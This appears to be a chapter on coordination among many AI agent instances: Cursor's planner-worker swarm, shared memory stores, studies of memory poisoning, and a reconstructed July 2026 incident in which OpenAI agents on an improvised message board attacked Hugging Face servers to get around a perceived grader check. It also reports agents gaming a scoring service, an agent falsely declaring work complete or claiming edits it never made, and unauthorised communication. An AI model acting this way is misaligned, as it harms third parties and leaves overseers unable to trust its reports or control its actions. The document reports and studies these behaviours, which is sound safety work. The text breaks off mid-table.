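### Cursor's shared file

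Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by Cursor in January 2026, describes agents that had worked on single projects for weeks. The company began with agents of equal rank, which coordinated through a shared file protected by a lock. Each agent used the file to check what the others were doing, claim a task and update its own status.

The agents handled the lock badly. Some held it too long or never released it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock at all. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later and longer account, adds that more prompting didn't help. Even when the locking worked, 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. (The later account says one to three.)

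The group's throughput gives an estimate of how long each agent held the lock. Suppose one agent working alone takes T minutes to complete a cycle of work and holds the lock for s of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group can complete at most one cycle every s minutes, which is T/s times the throughput of one agent. If the lock held the group to the throughput of two agents, s was half of T, and if it held the group to that of three, s was a third of T. In a 12-minute cycle, each agent would have held the lock for four to six minutes. For 20 agents to run without slowing down, each could hold it for at most 36 seconds per cycle. The four to six minutes may include time when agents held the lock without needing it.

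At that throughput, the 20 agents spent on average only 10–15% of their time on productive work. Adding agents would have lengthened the queue without increasing output.

Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Work continued for long periods without progress. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for a hard problem or for the project as a whole. According to the later account, the agents were also avoiding conflict. Small changes are less likely to clash with another agent's, but a browser engine also needs large ones.

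### Planners and workers

Cursor then gave agents different roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start other planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and pushed the result without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh.

The later account describes the earlier attempts that led to this design. In one, a planner wrote out the whole plan, and an "executor" was responsible for carrying it out with the workers' help. This version could go no faster than its slowest worker, and the plan was hard to change when new problems appeared. Cursor then dropped the judge and gave the planning to the executor, which now had to plan, explore, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. The executor slept at random, did the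 workers' jobs itself and declared the project complete when it wasn't.

In the final design, one root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker has its own copy of the repository. When a worker finishes, the harness sends the worker's handoff to the planner that asked for the work. The handoff includes concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the plan, so the planner can adjust later tasks.

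The workers no longer compete over a shared list, but their changes can still conflict when merged. Cursor first used an "integrator" agent to check and merge everything, but with hundreds of workers it became a bottleneck, much like the merge queue in the textbook project. Cursor removed it because workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

Cursor also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents overwrote each other's attempts to fix it. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour. If each commit had to pass a full set of tests before the next could start, the tests would have to finish within about 3.6 seconds to maintain that rate. Cursor accepted a small, steady number of errors, and suggests keeping a separate branch where an agent cleans up the code before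 a release.

Some shared locks remained in underlying tools such as Git and Cargo, which builds Rust programs. A single programmer rarely notices these locks, but when Cursor ran several hundred agents on one machine, the locks and the load on the disk slowed all the agents down.

Lin's accounts don't include a controlled comparison of the designs. Cursor also changed its models and prompts during the project, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the harness or the models. The case for separate roles is plausible, but it depends mainly on one company's observations of its own system.

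### How good was the browser?

Cursor tested the system by asking it to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote over a million lines of code across 1,000 files in nearly a week. The first outside reactions were sceptical. On 16 January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) complained that Cursor had provided no working version of the code, build instructions or reproducible demonstration.

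Three days later, Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reported that the repository now had instructions, and that he had followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was legible, with some misplaced quotation marks. He took these faults as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. In *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, Goldman (2026) quoted Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

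Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the browser's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of the systems the company sees. The company, which sells software for such analyses, estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a system rated 4. The architecture scored 2.1 because its parts depended heavily on each other. Maintainability matters when a project passes from instance to instance, because each new instance has to understand the code before changing it. However, Lin writes that new agents could still understand the code and make progress, which the analysis did not test.

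The number of lines is a poor measure of what the swarm achieved. Software Improvement Group counted over 3 million, three times Cursor's own figure, and estimated that a human team would need about 110 person-years to write them. But *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how one person directing a single agent built a 20,000-line browser in three days that displays ordinary web pages. Willison puts Cursor's project at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two programs don't do the same things, so the ratio doesn't measure waste, but producing a first working version of a browser clearly didn't require hundreds of agents.

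### Does it help if the agents talk?

Cursor's workers did not talk to each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can coordinate by sending messages. Each of its 652 tasks gives two agents different features to add to the same program. The features are compatible but usually require changes to the same code. Each agent works in its own container and can message the other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features.

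Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. This comparison slightly favours the single agent because it reads both feature descriptions, while each agent in a pair sees only its own and has to learn about the other feature through messages. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

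Messages between agents made merge conflicts less common for most models but did not significantly improve success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the conflict rate was 29.4%, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their functions would use, and the merged program failed.

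Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts. In 42% of them, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's changes would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner was working in a separate copy and couldn't see whether the check was there. A shared store could reduce this problem if agents pushed small changes often, because they could then read each other's code instead of relying on messages.

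### Swarms that build a game

In August 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups of agents running newer models than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both date from 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents. Each swarm had 12 hours to create a text-based open-world fantasy game that ran in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the test with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5.

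Anthropic measured what share of the agents' pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes, ended up in the main code. That share fell as the swarms grew, steeply so for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In swarms of 80, these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, about 11 or 12 per agent, and closed few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The newer models merged most of theirs.

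A high merge rate can mean that agents combined their work well or that they never touched the same files, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. If an agent wrote a share w of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − w, the part that others wrote. Its overall score is an average across files, in which files it wrote more of count for more:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

For example, an agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another scores (0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25 = 0.15. An agent that wrote half of every file it touched scores 0.5.

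Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so other agents' changes had little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while sharing a relatively large amount of code, though every model shared little.

Agents that keep to their own files aren't necessarily making a mistake. Lyu and colleagues note that Anthropic's tool for agent teams tells agents to work on separate sets of files. This keeps merges simple, but it doesn't prevent stale reads like the one in the canary test, and an agent that finds a fault in another agent's file may not fix it.

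The measurements also don't cover the quality of the games, which were all bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Assigning roles in the prompt made little difference, and neither did naming one agent as chief executive and telling the rest to take tasks from it. This seems to conflict with Cursor's experience, possibly because Cursor built the roles into its harness, where each worker received one task and couldn't communicate with other workers, while Anthropic's agents could ignore their roles and keep working.

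### When instances make the same choice

Copies of one model often don't act independently, although the calculation at the start of this section assumed they do. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work in a repository, and branches keep agents' changes apart only if they have different names. In another test, Anthropic asked a swarm to have each agent build something impressive. Over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

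Every method in this section works less well when instances behave alike. Instances that agree on which task is best are more likely to try to take the same lock. Under optimistic control, they are more likely to submit competing changes, and if they wait the same length of time before retrying, they clash again. Programmers have long dealt with repeated clashes by making each program wait a random time before retrying. The harness can also add each instance's number to its branch names, so that instances that choose the same name still create different branches.

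The same habit can overwhelm a shared service. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Just 22 such programs, each sending 30 requests a second, would reach that total in about an hour. An agent may gain an advantage by asking more often if it is the only one doing so, but when every instance does it, none gains an advantage and the queue uses its capacity to refuse requests. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules for using the queue, though it adds that success would depend on the model's willingness to cooperate. An operator can avoid that uncertainty by limiting how often each instance may ask.

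## What does a shared memory add, and how do errors spread through it?

Instances can test shared code by running it, but most entries in a memory store are sentences, such as "the payment service needs a restart after each update", and a new instance has to decide whether to believe them. It also has to find the right entry among possibly thousands, some of which are no longer true.

### How instances write and find entries

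GitHub (2026), a company that hosts code repositories, describes a memory store that several of its Copilot programming agents share. In its example, an agent reviewing a change notices that the developer updated the same version number in three files. The agent calls a tool that stores an entry with four parts:

- **Subject:** keeping the version number synchronised.
- **Fact:** the number must match in the client software, the server and the documentation.
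- **Citations:** the file and line number of each of the three places.
- **Reason:** a mismatch can cause failures or subtle bugs, so future updates should change all three.

When another agent starts work on the same repository, the harness puts the most recent entries into its context. If the agent then changes the version number in one file, its context already shows that the other two must change too.

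Choosing the most recent entries is simple, but they may have nothing to do with the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a more common method, in which the store keeps an *embedding* of each entry, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The store converts an instance's question into a list of the same kind and returns the entries with the most similar lists. A usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

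cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings are much longer.

The most similar entry isn't always the most useful one. In an example from *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a user asks, "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a general sentence about crashes may be closer to the wording of the question. Two remedies are to have the model rewrite the question before searching and to search for the agent's current subgoal as well.

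Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store that the harness attaches to each run as a folder of text documents. The instance browses and edits these like any other files, without a special search tool. One store can hold 10,000 entries. Developers who edit entries through Anthropic's API can protect them with optimistic concurrency control.

Some evidence favours browsing over search. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried three ways for research agents to share findings: a keyword search, a remote search tool designed for agents, and a copy of all the findings in each agent's own workspace. The local copies worked best. Agents used the remote tool much like a keyword search, but browsing the local copies led them to findings they would not have known to look for. The researchers saw this during development and did not confirm it at full scale. Browsing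 also uses context, so it probably becomes less practical as a store grows.

### Merging entries and removing old ones

When many instances write to one store, they record the same fact in different words. *Agentsensus* (2026) describes how one system, built for agents that share a fictional world, merges such entries:

1. The system splits a new note into statements that each make sense alone.
2. It compares each statement with the whole store and selects up to five entries with a cosine similarity above 0.70.
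3. A language model judges whether one of them means the same thing.
4. If so, the system keeps the shorter text and lists the owners of both versions. Otherwise it adds a new entry.

Keeping the shorter text saves context but may drop a condition. If one entry reads "the test fails on Windows" and another reads "the test fails on Windows only after midnight", a careless judgement in step 3 would leave only the vaguer entry. A merged entry with two owners may also look as if two agents observed the fact, even if the second learned it from the first.

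Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that cleans up a memory store used by Anthropic's hosted agents. The job reads the existing store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates and replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. Because the latest value could itself be a mistake, it helps that the job never changes the original store. A developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

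Entries that were true when written can cause harm once they go stale. In the earlier example of the broken test, suppose instance A had written, "The invoice_date test is broken, so ignore it." Instance B repairs the test but leaves the note. A month later, someone introduces a real bug into the invoicing code and the test correctly fails. Instance C reads the note, ignores the failure and approves the faulty code.

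GitHub tries to prevent this by telling agents to check an entry's citations before using the entry. If A had cited the line with the old date, C would open that line, find a different date and know the note was outdated. C should then store a corrected entry. If the citations still support an entry and it proves useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, Copilot deletes facts that go unused for 28 days.

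To test the check, GitHub planted facts that contradicted the code, with citations to irrelevant or non-existent lines. In every case, the agents noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries. These were easy cases, because a false entry is harder to spot when the cited line seems to support it. Some useful entries also have no line to cite, such as a note that two days of work on a different design had failed. And the check is only an instruction, which the model might not follow. These results therefore don't establish the claim in GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

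GitHub also compared agents with and without the memory in everyday use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had the memory and 83% when it did not. Feedback on the reviewing agent's comments was positive 77% of the time with memory and 75% without. GitHub has an interest in a good result, but it tested the agents on developers' real work, and the reported gains are modest.

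A shared memory can also be limited to selected entries. *Learning to Share* (2026) trained a system to choose which intermediate steps parallel teams should put into a common memory. Teams with this memory finished 8.4 minutes sooner on average than teams without one, and generally got more answers right.

### Forty-five agents look for vulnerabilities

In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic also tested whether a shared forum helps agents find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could exploit. It gave 45 agents the same instructions and asked them to search 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they reviewed one another's findings on the forum. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one where to look. The results with Claude Mythos Preview were:

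| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core code |

The group with the forum found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token, but roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories, where the independent agents weren't supposed to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable if only findings inside the core directories count. Even if all 27 million tokens are attributed to those findings, the group used about 200,000 tokens per vulnerability, still fewer than the independent agents used. However, 21 findings are too few for a precise comparison.

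Anthropic gave the agents both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search. A third group with only that freedom would have shown how much the forum contributed. The agents did make some use of each other, since they built tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability. The model also mattered, because a group running Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

Together the two methods produced 275 findings but had only 12 in common, so the larger group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. This task also suits a group, because an agent that misses one flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work.

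Comparisons like this one need equal token budgets, because a group can do better simply by doing more work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and on a separate test of web research, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

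### Research agents with and without a forum

Wen and colleagues gave a group of agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. They measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's score on the same test. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The agents posted findings to a forum and uploaded their code to shared storage. Both were outside the agents' workspaces, so no agent could accidentally delete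 the records.

This result shows what such a group can do, but not how much the forum helped, since the people spent far less time on the problem. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring service, and they exploited this. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest, while others changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which was correct. Wen and colleagues tried two methods on new datasets, and one worked on both datasets while the other worked on only one. They also tried one of the best methods on a production model, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

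The forum did not keep the agents' ideas varied. When all nine chose their own directions, they soon settled on a few, such as training a model on its own answers. Agents that each started from a different assigned direction improved faster and ended with better results. Both groups had the forum, so this comparison doesn't show why the ideas converged. Reading each other's posts may have narrowed the agents' ideas, or they may have converged because they shared weights.

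Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested the forum more directly. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct a fault in a small model, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent began each attempt in a new session by reading a record of its earlier attempts and a leaderboard of all the agents' methods. On sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it, measured from the original model's score. Each figure comes from one trial, so the difference could be due to chance.

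These agents also converged, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic kind of training. But assigning different directions to five agents didn't help here, and groups with more varied ideas did no better. Whether variety is worth enforcing seems to depend on the problem.

### How large should the group be?

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared independent agents with teams at equal budgets. They used 12 tasks in which software can score every attempt, such as speeding up a program or writing a formal proof. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, for 12 hours. With a budget of 100 agents, the agents could work independently, in ten separate teams of ten, or as one team of 100. Team members shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In each case, only the best solution counted.

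Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average score 27% higher. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested a team that large. On two of those four, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents.

The reason is partly statistical. Suppose one attempt has an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much the scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N independent attempts is

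μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives:

- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
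- Ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92

Sharing raised the average score per attempt, and separate teams provided ten chances of an unusually good result. One large team has only one chance, so its expected score is its average. That average fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. The formula is approximate because many scores don't follow a bell curve, but it correctly predicted whether small teams or independent agents would score higher on 9 of the 12 tasks.

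In the same experiments, teams did worse when one agent assigned the work, although Cursor found planners useful. The tasks may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues wanted one best solution, while Cursor's browser had many parts that different workers could build but that had to fit together.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) found a less consistent advantage with four agents. Agents that shared experience produced faster programs than agents working independently in five of seven comparisons, but the paper did not measure efficiency at equal compute.

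A shared history can also hold a team of agents back. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, let four agents see one another's solutions to a programming contest problem. After 30 attempts each, the agents had almost stopped improving, and another 30 attempts raised the best score by only 1.4%. When the researchers instead deleted all records and sessions except the best solution and started four fresh agents from it, the same number of attempts raised the score by 9.2%, at a lower cost. The size of this gain is uncertain because it varied widely across three trials.

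As their sessions grew, the agents made smaller changes. Before the first reset in the main experiment, a team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines to 30. The resets seem to contradict Mishra-Sharma's advice to keep a list of failed approaches. But in the contest, a new attempt takes little effort, a program scores it immediately, and the best solution already includes most of what worked. Deleting the list would do more harm in a project where repeating a failed approach takes days.

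### Five judges who read the same note

Suppose five instances independently judge whether a change to a program is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. Their majority is right if at least three of them are:

- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 20.5%
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 41.0%
- All five are right: 0.8⁵ ≈ 32.8%

Suppose five instances each reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then right about 94% of the time. If one instance instead writes its verdict in the shared store and the other four copy it, the majority is right only when the first instance is, which is 80% of the time. The rate of wrong decisions rises from about 6% to 20%.

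Copying also makes a wrong decision look better supported. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely at the start, and one verdict of "safe" makes the odds 4 to 1 that the change is safe. Five independent verdicts of "safe" would make the odds 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, but five copies of one verdict leave them at 4 to 1. A later reader who finds five matching entries can't tell whether they are independent unless the store also records where each instance got its answer.

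Instances with the same weights can make the same mistake even without reading each other's notes, so 94% is the best case. An operator can at least prevent copying by having each instance record its verdict before it sees the others' verdicts. Separating the teams in Wang and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, since a mistake on one team's forum could not reach the other nine teams.

### Facts that one agent knows, and sources that lie

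Copying would matter less if a group could recognise when one member knows better. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s with *hidden-profile* tasks. Suppose four people must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know that Ana has more experience and better references, but only one knows that Ana has lost the licence the job requires. Ben is the better choice, but the group will choose him only if that person mentions the licence and the others take it seriously. A review of such studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spent much more time discussing facts everyone knew than facts only one member knew.

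A good test has to distinguish failures to share information from failures to reason about it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) suggests that agents should answer correctly at least 80% of the time when they have all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when they have only their own share, before any discussion.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four Claude instances, with 400 trials for each model. Each group voted on which of two options to choose in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property. Groups running Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models scored between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single instance with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because they did not combine what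 their members knew.

A shared store might solve part of this problem. If every instance had to write down all its facts before the discussion, none could forget to mention one. The other instances would still have to give one decisive entry more weight than several that point the other way. Anthropic's groups held discussions without a memory store, so the test doesn't show how well this would work.

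Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, knowing whom to ignore. An instance made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the instance that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped. If two scouts called a road slow and a third called it fast, the instance could begin to suspect the third.

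As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. None of the models was told to look for a liar, but an operator could easily add that warning.

Anthropic points out that making a model more or less trusting in general would improve one result and worsen the other. A model does better on the hidden-profile test if it listens to a lone dissenter, but better on the scout test if it ignores one. The right response depends on what evidence the dissenter can show and how reliable it has been. A shared store makes this harder to judge because two entries that agree may both come from the same mistaken note, whereas the scouts observed the world separately.

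### Entries planted by an attacker

An attacker can exploit this trust through *memory poisoning*, getting a false or harmful entry into the store. The attacker does not need direct access, because an agent may read a web page or tool output that contains the attacker's text and save part of it as a useful fact. Later instances find the entry among other instances' notes, with no sign of its source.

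*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences. Poisoned entries moved the agents' answers towards the attacker's goal in 55% to 67% of cases. With clean memories, the same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly, so accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor measure of resistance to poisoning. Entries from other agents or tools did more harm than entries from users, which is a particular problem for shared stores, where most entries come from other agents.

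*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison spread through all five memory systems it tested, but to very different extents. Mem0, one of the five, uses a language model to extract facts from a session before storing them. Only about 61% of the planted entries got into its memory, perhaps because the extraction left out some of the attacker's text. Planting an entry halfway through a task reduced its later effects but did not eliminate them.

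Some earlier results probably overstated the danger. One attack had a reported success rate of over 95% at getting entries into memory, which *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes largely to idealised conditions. Another attack had to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates from memory would stop it, as *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out.

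A planted entry is most dangerous if the instances it misleads write new entries that repeat it. Suppose n instances read a false entry before it expires, a fraction p of them believe it, and a fraction q of those write it down again. Each false entry then produces an average of

R = n × p × q

new ones. With 40 readers, of whom 10% believe the entry and half of those repeat it, R is 2, and the number of new false entries doubles at each step. If a check stops three quarters of the believers, R falls to 0.5 and the error dies out. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same calculation applies to honest mistakes.

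Such a check has to look beyond the wording of an entry. Content filters and attempts to clean the memory both failed against the earlier attack with the 95% success rate, because the planted entries contained plausible reasoning and nothing obviously harmful. GitHub's agents did better by comparing entries with the code, but GitHub's test used only fakes that were easy to detect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that defences against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only meant to read, do not fully protect against poisoned memories. It also found that writing and retrieving entries freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. An operator who halves the number of instances that read each entry also halves R, but fewer instances can then benefit from true entries.

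## What happened when isolated agents found a shared message board in July 2026?

Operators created the stores described so far and decided which instances could use them. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a place where they could all write, and used it as a message board. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

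Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mainly covers how the agents reasoned and worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

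### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. To prove success, an agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that the target program protects. Under the instructions, each agent could use only one specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another method.

In many tasks, agents could not reach the flag through the specified vulnerability, which the test's creators had not intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that this affected 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved: (93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47.

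OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of runs on 7 July, some with budgets large enough to last for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards against hacking. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board, but only a small minority of all agents took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 runs, for example, 1,200 participants would be 6% of them.

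### Earlier boards and missed warnings

Agents had been leaving each other notes for two months. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a file it could not reach left a note on an internal server, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI ran the server to supply agents with software packages, but it passed all three tests for a shared store.

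OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official collaboration tool. When it later reviewed its training records, it found that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels for communicating even with the tool switched off, and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data they weren't meant to share, became much more common. OpenAI believes the models had generalised from the official tool to these other channels. It infers this from past records, and training a similar model without the tool would be a better test.

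Some people at OpenAI saw signs of this before July. In late May, a team noticed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using another board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided the run did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the earlier board, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

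### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The main events, mostly as Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them, were:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 17:00 | Some agents begin using a smaller board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent called PHASEONE10841 posts the first message on the main board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, about 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
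| 9 July, morning | A second agent with PHASEONE10841's task arrives and begins to organise the others |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, early morning | Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Most messages on the board concern the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain |

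PHASEONE10841 took its name from its task. It had concluded that its specified vulnerability could never reveal the flag, and its first message asked for ideas: "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01, seven hours before that message. That entry may have been a test, since Wijk and colleagues report that the agent found it could write to the board about seven hours before it thought of sending messages.

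The board gained 53 participants in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches of runs on 10 and 11 July, so the group's growth depended partly on how many new agents OpenAI started, not just on how attractive the board was to those already running.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out any task's flag without solving the task, and another later confirmed that it worked. But the agents had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. They spent the next few days looking for a way around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had.

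This resembles the copied verdicts in the previous section. Hundreds of agents acted as though the check existed, but their agreement was weak evidence because they had drawn the same conclusion from the same paper.

Agents looking for a way around the check attacked Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the test. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were taking part when an agent confirmed that the first method of extracting data worked, and the share soon passed 90%, though some joined only briefly. By that afternoon, the attack accounted for roughly 60% of the board's messages and files. Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions.

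OpenAI said that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

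The attack had faded before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and none of the 11 most important coordinators remained. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not discussed a shared deadline. The attack may have faded because it lost its coordinators, but it had also produced little of use for the test.

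On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups didn't need to be running at the same time for this to happen.

### What the agents posted

Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries from 7 to 13 July by searching for patterns in the text:

| Type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
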